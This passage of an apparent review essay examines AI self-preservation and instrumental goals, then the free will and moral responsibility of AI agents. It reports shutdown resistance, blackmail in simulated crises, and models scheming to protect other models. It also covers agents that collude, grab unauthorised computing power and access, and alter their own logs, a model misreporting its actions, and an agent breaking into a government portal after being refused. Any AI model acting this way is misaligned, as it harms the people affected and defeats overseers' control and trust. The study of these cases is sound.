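OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. One would expect these results if the models were trying to finish the task. Gemini's written reasoning also supports this explanation. When it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to complete the task or at least save its progress.

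Imitation, or something close to it, may have contributed to those failures. In 89 per cent of them, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the actual challenge. If it was treating the shutdown as a puzzle to get past, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do under a real threat.

A model that never failed in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, and a company that ran it millions of times would see thousands of failures at that rate. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work in other settings, and it accepts that the models may have a mild preference for survival that this test is too noisy to detect.

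One commenter on the post thinks the researchers missed the point, because the models realised that preventing shutdown would help them finish their work, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and complied only because they gave even higher priority to following explicit instructions. Nobody can write an instruction in advance for every harmful action that might be useful. Another commenter distinguishes resisting shutdown because it would interrupt the present task from a general habit of self-preservation acquired in training, and says the first is enough to explain the results. Both can be right. The experiment is good evidence that these models did not value survival for its own sake, but resisting shutdown to finish a task is the simplest example of instrumental convergence, not an alternative to it.

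### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in simulated crises. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that several models attempted blackmail when they had no other way to achieve their assigned goal.

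An attempt to finish the task could explain that result. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenario made harmful action the only way to preserve the goal, so a model might have treated blackmail as the solution to a problem. Some models also reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than any interest of their own.

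Other results are harder to explain in this way. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports that models sometimes used blackmail when the only threat was replacement, and that explicit safety warnings did not reliably stop them. This could indicate a drive to survive, but it is at least as plausible that the models were imitating fiction. The scenario included a secret affair discovered hours before a shutdown, and thriller writers include such details for a character to use.

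*Existential Indifference* describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues that avoids a thriller-like plot. A model decides whether a company should replace one piece of software with another. In one version the model is the software already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. If it exaggerates the cost of switching only when it is the software in use, its judgement depends on its role. The model has no unfinished task that could explain the difference, but a model that imitates people defending their jobs would show the same bias.

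Experiments in which one model protects another give imitation more support. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another model in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of friendly interaction. A drive for its own survival would not explain this. Finishing the task is a poor explanation too. A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal, but Song, whose team ran the experiments on protecting other models, told Fortune that the prompts in those experiments contained no such language. A model could have learned to protect a friend from human writing, which is full of people who do so.

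Whatever its source, self-protective behaviour can persist beyond a particular scenario. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers that treated their own continued operation as worth preserving. In a later test, one of these models played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration and argued to be kept running, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. The training examples were single exchanges, but the attitude carried over into conversations of up to eight turns.

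Newer models are also capable of coercion. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on 14 models from six companies, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic describes the simulations as an active search for misbehaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use. But it also cites an incident outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, although nobody had threatened to shut it down.

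### The Hugging Face attack and GPT-6.1 Astra

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test of hacking skill that was not designed to provoke self-preservation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The creators of the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to break into in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

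The agents soon found a way to produce the answers, but they did not use it because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to deceive this imagined scorer. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

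Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk, and some ended their own runs to gather information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, which makes sense because those agents had the least to lose. If the agents had been driven to keep each run going, such volunteers would have been hard to find. The agents could still have wanted to preserve the underlying model, since ending a run leaves the model's weights intact.

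The agents did pursue other goals on Bostrom's list. To get a passing score, they acquired computing power and system access that nobody had given them, and they tried to alter the records of their own actions. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why so many joined in. The conclusions about motives are tentative because Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on an AI model to read the transcripts. They found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

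OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding a related problem. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. These failures concern how far the model would go to complete a task, and a model could fail in these ways without wanting to survive.

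The likely cause is a conflict between two things OpenAI wanted from the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour. If training rewards a model for getting past obstacles, it may treat the need for a user's permission as another obstacle. Greater capability does not always have this effect. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

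### Means and ends that nobody chose

There is now strong evidence that agents form instrumental goals nobody chose. No user asked for extra computing power, a personal attack on a volunteer or a way around a shutdown, but each was useful for something a user or developer had asked for. Such goals should disappear when they stop being useful, as resistance to shutdown did when Google DeepMind moved the shutdown to the end of the task. Developers can therefore reduce them by making priorities clear and not setting impossible tasks. But more capable agents will find more goals that are useful to them, so developers would have to anticipate more of them.

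Whether these goals become dangerous depends on what else the agent values. Thorstad points out that the shutdown tests involved no significant harm, and that an agent valuing human welfare even moderately would have a reason to accept shutdown if continuing would cause a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack makes this argument less reassuring, because the agents understood they were doing wrong and did it anyway. But breaking into a company's servers is very far from a catastrophe.

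An agent that valued survival for its own sake would be a different problem, because that goal would remain after the task was finished and clear instructions might not override it. The evidence that agents have such a goal is weak. The most suggestive result is that agents have resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement, but imitation could explain this. Nevertheless, training can turn a means into an end. Thorstad describes a simple program trained to open chests with keys, which learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. When keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent trained on thousands of long tasks that required it to keep running could learn to value running in the same way.

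Thorstad doubts that systems trained on broad human knowledge would make such a crude mistake, since any current language model can explain why collecting keys would miss the point of the game. But a model can explain a goal without being motivated by it. A better test is to shut an agent down after it finishes its work and see whether it resists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini passed this test after working on a few maths problems. Repeating it with agents trained to work for days would be more informative, because staying in operation would have helped them earn rewards far more often during training.

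## Whether artificial agents can choose freely, and who answers for what they do

The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and carried it out anyway. If human employees had done this, people would ask whether they had acted freely and who should answer for it. The fact that a computer only follows its program doesn't settle whether the agents acted freely, because a brain only follows the laws of physics, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that leaves people any freedom.

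Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that it cannot. List cites a recent survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Free-will sceptics say that nobody has free will. The biologist Robert Sapolsky argues that a person's genes, upbringing and circumstances, none of which she chose, account for everything she does. The philosopher Derk Pereboom adds that chance would not give anyone free will, because nobody controls a random event in her own brain. The same point applies to language models, which usually generate each token by a weighted random draw. The draw makes a model's answers harder to predict, but it would not make the model any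 freer.

### Three conditions for free will

List counts a system as having free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, acting toward goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, or of states that function the same way. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action is open to it. And it must have causal control, meaning its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. He takes these conditions from ordinary judgements about people. A court treats someone who planned a crime differently from someone who did harm while sleepwalking, but it doesn't ask whether the planner could break the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed her character. Nobody could pass that test, so it wouldn't distinguish the planner from the sleepwalker.

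To test whether a system meets the conditions, List adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the method of explaining a thing's behaviour by what it believes and wants. Dennett sometimes treated anything that this method predicts well as an agent by definition. List treats the method's success only as evidence of agency. In his view, agency is a fact about the system, and observers can be wrong about it.

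Critics doubt that language models have beliefs. A model may tell one user that a bridge is safe and another that it isn't, depending on how each phrased the question, and a person who did this would seem to have no settled opinion. In response, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, just as they help a person plan a journey from Prague to Toronto. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that models represent places and dates internally in ways that hold up when the prompt is reworded. This is better evidence for beliefs than for desires, since representing where Toronto is doesn't require a desire to go there. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes coherently but worked no harder for the ones they ranked highly.

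Causal control has a more exact definition. A state is the "difference-making cause" of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have the state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had the state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

A committee member's intention to vote yes passes both tests. Without it she would keep her arm down, and with it she would raise her arm even if she were sitting in a different chair. The exact state of her neurons fails the first test, because she would still have raised her arm if one neuron had fired a millisecond later. List concludes that the intention explains the vote and the exact state of her brain does not, although her brain implements the intention.

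Researchers can try both tests on a language model because they can change its internal states. When Sen Sharma and colleagues altered a coding model's internal signals about its next task, the code it wrote usually changed to match. This comes close to satisfying both counterfactuals. But the signals only recorded somebody else's instructions, so a model could have this kind of control without any desire of its own.

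### One physical future, two open choices

Alternative possibilities are the hardest condition for a deterministic system to meet. If a computer's present state allows only one next state, the computer seems unable to do anything other than what it does. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) replies that this argument fails to distinguish two levels of description.

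Suppose a hiker reaches a fork. The left path is shorter and the right path has a view, and she cares about both. Call this psychological state A. Many different arrangements of the particles in her body would count as A. Take two of them, a₁ and a₂, and suppose that physics allows each only one successor:

| Physical state at the fork | Only possible physical successor | Psychological state at the fork | What she does |
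|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | b₁ | A | B: takes the short path |
| a₂ | c₁ | A | C: takes the path with the view |

Each row has only one possible outcome. Someone who knew the hiker was in a₁ could predict that she would take the short path. But A appears in both rows, so either B or C can follow it. List calls whatever is compatible with A, her psychological state, "agentially possible", and he argues that people who ask whether she could have taken the other path are asking about A, not a₁.

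He makes this precise by defining determinism in terms of whole histories. A level of description is deterministic if any two histories that match up to some moment also match afterwards. A physical history that passes through a₁ and one that passes through a₂ do not match at the fork, so they can diverge without breaking this rule. But if the two histories are psychologically the same up to the fork, their psychological descriptions match until then and diverge afterwards, which does break the rule. The world is then deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the psychological level.

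One could object that this openness comes only from leaving out detail. The description "a coin under a cup" fits both heads and tails, but nobody thinks the coin has a choice. List answers that the best theories of human behaviour operate at the psychological level. Economists and psychologists explain what people do by the options they had and how they evaluated them, and no useful theory explains coins this way. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, rejects List's conclusion. He builds a probabilistic model from assumptions to which List's account is committed, and in that model determinism at the physical level makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

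*No Easy Compatibilism* explains why an approach like List's is attractive. Many earlier compatibilists had to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, which many philosophers find unacceptable. It is not clear that List avoids this problem entirely. If the hiker had taken the path with the view, she would have been in a₂, and in a deterministic world her physical past would have been different too, even if she remembered the same life. The example does prove that physical determinism doesn't by itself imply psychological determinism. A sceptic can accept that and still say that the hiker, who was actually in a₁, was never going to see the view.

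List rejects an easier definition, on which an agent can do otherwise if an attempt to do so would succeed. He does so because people with a deep obsession may be psychologically incapable of trying. A language model could be in the same position. Suppose training had left a model unable even to begin a candid answer about the company that made it. It has the relevant information, so it would succeed if it tried, and the easier definition would count it as free to be candid even though it cannot try.

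It is difficult in practice to tell an agent that cannot do something from one that reliably chooses not to. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually allowed its own shutdown under one instruction and always did under a clearer one. Under the first instruction, the same description of its situation led to two outcomes, as A does, while under the second the model was completely predictable. List does not think predictability removes free will, since his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink and the order is still up to him. The better evidence is how behaviour changes when the reasons change, and Gemini's did change with its instructions. He accepts, though, that determinism at the psychological level would be a more serious challenge than physical determinism, and a very thorough science of language models might one day find psychological determinism in them.

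### Chess programs, hibernating agents and killer drones

List attributes free will to a system only where treating it as a choosing agent explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. By this test, List denies free will to a chess program, although it might seem to meet the conditions because it considers the legal moves, ranks them by an objective and plays the best one. A simpler description treats the program as a rule that takes each board position to exactly one next position. This rule mentions no goals or options, and it seems to explain the moves equally well. A thermostat's behavior can likewise be explained without saying that it wants a warm room. The delivery planner, which only multiplies and adds a few numbers, would presumably fail the test for the same reason.

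List himself acknowledges that anyone who needs the program's objective to write down the rule may not have eliminated the choice. Another difficulty is that his threshold seems to depend on what people happen to know. If a model qualifies because mechanical explanations of it are practically out of reach, better tools for examining neural networks might deprive it of free will without changing it. Since List treats explanations as evidence, he can say that the tools would reveal that the model never had free will. The tools would also need to do more than display the weights, because several billion numbers do not explain why a model refused one request and granted another.

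Many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant until it wakes, and claims only that a system has free will while it is choosing. It may be choosing for long periods, like the military drone he imagines, which watches a coastline and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. Waiting for instructions is also weak evidence against free will, since many employees wait for an assignment and then carry it out in their own way.

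Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, uses the same three conditions and argues that agents built from a language model with added memory and planning already meet them. This is a stronger claim than List's, whose main aim is to set out a test, not to settle whether any current system passes it. Martela's two cases, described in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. He says people have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them.

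Voyager is the more convincing case. It sets itself tasks and revises its plans when they fail, and saying that it is digging because it needs iron for a pickaxe explains more than any account of its weights could. But its makers gave it the general aim of exploring, so its freedom lies mostly in choosing how to pursue that aim. The drone is weaker evidence, because whoever invents a machine also decides what it can do. Martela says these agents have "functional free will", as distinct from "physical free will". List dislikes this distinction because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. On his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

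### Whether the conditions ask too little

Great apes probably meet the three conditions, and List thinks that companies and other organised groups arguably do as well. Some readers will take free will in companies as a sign that the definition is wrong. List's definition also doesn't require consciousness, so under it a system could have free will without experiencing anything. He argues that stricter definitions tend to require something that people lack too. Dennett described a human being as a collection of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, so if being made of mindless parts disqualifies a machine, it also disqualifies us.

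That defence works against demands for miraculous powers, but ordinary adults do meet some conditions stricter than List's. An agent could pass his test and still be what Frankfurt called a wanton, with no preference about which of its desires moves it. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, also defends a compatibilist kind of free will for language models, but emphasises whether a system responds to reasons. It seems best to treat List's conditions as describing a basic form of freedom. He allows that free will comes in degrees, so he could accept that an adult who reviews a vow of celibacy has much more of it than Voyager.

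Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, objects instead that machines act, but not on their own. He distinguishes several grades of agency. A robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has the simplest kind. More advanced agents pursue their goals within rules, some of them under an authority who can stop them or take over. "Responsible" agents can also understand criticism of their conduct and respond by defending or changing it. Nyholm thinks automated cars and military robots work in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage. For example, a passenger and her automated car drive to the airport together, with the passenger in charge.

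List can accept all of this, because people who work under supervision still make choices. Nyholm's argument is more about blame. As *Instrumental Robots* reconstructs it, he infers that people act together with the machine from the premise that they supervise it. That premise was reasonable in 2017 for a car with somebody at the wheel, but it is less reasonable for a software agent that works for hours while nobody watches. Language models also show at least the outward signs of Nyholm's responsible agency, since they can discuss objections to their work and revise the work.

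### Agents whose makers chose their character

An agent that meets all three conditions may still seem unfree once people learn how it came to want what it wants. In a case from the textbook chapter *No Freedom*, Tia hypnotises Colton, who then gets angry at Kabir, decides to tackle him and does so. Colton does what he decided to do, but not of his own free will. List can easily explain this, because the hypnosis was so powerful that Colton could not have decided otherwise.

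Pereboom constructed four cases that are harder to answer. In each, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, after thinking it over, and satisfies the conditions that compatibilists usually propose. Only the cause of his selfishness changes. The last column adds rough AI counterparts, which are not Pereboom's.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Rough counterpart in AI |
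|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists adjust his brain as he thinks | An engineer alters a model's internal signals while it runs |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | A developer trains a disposition into a model before release |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly as a child | Many people's writing and ratings shape a model together |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world | A disposition emerges that nobody intended |

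Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and to find no difference between one case and the next that could make him responsible. If there is none, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

The philosopher Alfred Mele reaches a similar point with a single intervention. In his example, a goddess called Diana knows everything about a deterministic universe. She assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom because she has worked out it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will decide thirty years later to do a particular thing she wants done. Ernie has a normal life and as much self-control as anyone. If Diana's plan makes him unfree, it is hard to say why a man with an identical life would be free merely because his egg formed in the usual way.

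Humans are like the second man, because genes have no intentions. A trained model is closer to Plum in the second case, since its developers choose many of its dispositions on purpose. It is less like Ernie, because Diana foresees his exact act, while developers sometimes fail to foresee even a model's general character. For example, training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile in conversations about other subjects.

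Some compatibilists look for a difference between Pereboom's cases. They may say, for instance, that a manipulator bypasses a person's ability to examine his own values, while a normal upbringing lets that ability develop. This would make a trained model less free than most people, because training shapes its dispositions before it can examine them. But infants also acquire their first values before they can examine them. Other compatibilists start from the belief that ordinary adults are responsible and conclude that Plum is too, even in the second case, provided that he has an ordinary adult's abilities. On their view, responsibility depends on what an agent can do now. List's test fits this second answer, because he thinks that no agent, human or artificial, could control everything that formed it.

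Suppose two models have identical weights, but a developer deliberately gave the first its dispositions, while a fault in a data centre happened to produce the second. Both would respond in the same way to every argument and every threat. It would be strange to call one free and the other unfree when they differ only in their origin. This counts against the idea that a maker's intention removes freedom, but it does not refute the sceptic, who can say that neither model is free.

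Intention matters more when people assign blame, because someone who deliberately shaped an agent can share the blame for what it does. A man who brings up an orphan as a pickpocket shares the guilt for what the orphan steals as an adult, although the adult thief is also guilty. A developer who trained a model to cheat its users could share guilt in the same way, unlike the genes that shape a person. Developers can also still retrain or withdraw the model, a power parents do not have over an adult child. That power gives developers a reason to answer for the model's conduct whether or not the model has free will.

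### Freedom without responsibility

List treats free will as a descriptive matter, because saying that a system has it is a claim about how best to explain its behaviour. He treats moral responsibility as normative, and holds that it requires both free will and moral agency, which includes the capacity to think in moral terms. A chimpanzee may choose to take another's food, but it is not morally responsible for doing so. Martela also says that free will is not enough for responsibility, although he thinks that responsibility may move from developers to their agents as the agents become freer. He wants developers to know enough moral philosophy to give these agents a moral compass, because developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct a model.

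Wilby (2023), in *Sinful AI*, thinks that arguments about determinism are irrelevant to responsibility. He follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who understood responsibility as a practice of responding to one another with resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. A commuter who is shoved in the back resents the ill will behind the shove. She will stop if she learns that the other person tripped or is a small child, but not if she reads a persuasive book about determinism. On this view, a machine would be responsible to the extent that it could take part in this practice.

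Wilby uses the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility to show how an agent could be partly responsible. An act is attributable to an agent if it reflects what the agent deeply cares about. The agent is answerable for the act if it considered alternatives before choosing, and accountable if blame or gratitude would be a fitting response. Wilby suggests that an AI might be answerable and accountable for acts that were not attributable to it if it was sensitive to harm and could deliberate about means, but had no ends of its own.

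Accountability is the doubtful part of this proposal. In the practice that Wilby describes, blame should lead to remorse, and sincere remorse to forgiveness. A model with fixed weights can write a moving apology and then repeat the wrong with the next user. Developers can change its dispositions by retraining it, but that is closer to repair than to blame. A sceptic such as Pereboom would not regard the lack of blame as a loss. He thinks society may restrain dangerous people as it quarantines the sick, without claiming that they deserve to suffer. Society could restrain a dangerous model on the same grounds.

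### The responsibility gap

An artificial agent may be free enough to surprise its makers but understand too little about morality to be blamed for what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can do this, or can pass the responsibility to an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so at some point neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, and it would be unfair to blame either of them.

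Robert Sparrow applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. According to Nyholm, Sparrow argued that programmers cannot predict or control such a weapon, that a commander's orders do not fully determine what it does, and that nobody can punish the weapon because it cannot suffer. John Danaher describes a related "retribution gap", in which people who suffer harm want someone to punish but may find nobody who deserves it. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* explains that Danaher excludes robots because they lack the mental capacities and the sensitivity to moral reasons that would make blame appropriate.

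Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone. Someone who switches on a device she knows to be dangerous and random is responsible for the harm it does. He concludes that a responsibility gap could arise only if the machine were an autonomous agent in some significant sense, and he expects few such gaps because he thinks present machines act under human direction. But even a machine that did act on its own would be a poor excuse for the person who switched it on, just as a tiger's choice of victim doesn't excuse the zookeeper who left its cage open.

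Matthias's premise is also ambiguous. Developers usually cannot predict a particular act, such as which website an agent will break into on a given day, but they can often predict the kind of act, especially after it has happened once. Similarly, drivers know that accidents happen without knowing when they will have one. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whose proposal Nyholm discusses, would make all users of automated cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate the injured but would not satisfy people who want a culprit punished.

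### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered an Australian government website without permission. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent asked for certain data, was refused, and then got into an old portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance system Medicare. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The data were aggregate figures, and the government believes that the agent did not reach any personal information. Less than four months after the intrusion, a person apologised for it to a parliamentary committee.

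The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training, and emailed the government at a publicly available address on 10 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the committee in Sydney on 6 October and began with an apology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

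Kwon called the breach accidental, and nobody at OpenAI did intend it. But the agent's action does not look much like an accident. The agent had a goal, met an obstacle and found a way past it, which is the pattern List expects of a choice and quite unlike sleepwalking. Whether the agent also understood that it was doing wrong is a separate question, and Kwon could apologise without answering it.

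There were three failures, and the responsibility gap could apply only to the first, the agent's entry into the portal. OpenAI then failed to notice the intrusion for 54 days, which makes it hard to describe as a collaboration under human supervision. After learning of the breach, people at OpenAI waited another 30 days to tell the government, and deciding who was responsible for that delay doesn't require a theory of artificial agency. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said they had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email.

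In Nyholm's terms, Kwon showed responsible agency on the company's behalf when he accepted the criticism, gave the company's reasons, admitted they were inadequate and described what had changed. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. The monitoring had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. A model could have written an equally good apology but could not have committed the company to anything.

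The retribution gap did appear, at least for a time. Information Age reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable" and that OpenAI faced calls for legal repercussions. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

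In November the government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review. According to Infobae, companies will have to report immediately when a model acts out of control, and the government will study changes to the criminal law. HeadTopics adds that one option is a separate offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Such an offence would deal with much of Matthias's problem without settling whether the agent had free will, because a court would examine what the company did beforehand rather than what the model intended. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". OpenAI would now struggle to argue this, since it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

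The Medicare case was simple in one respect, because the same company had built the agent, set its task and operated it. The coding agent in Cheong and colleagues' example had a developer and a user who knew nothing of each other's decisions. If such an agent broke into a government portal, a law against failing to prevent the break-in would need to specify who was responsible for preventing it. Infobae notes that the Australian announcement does not yet define what counts as a model acting out of control.
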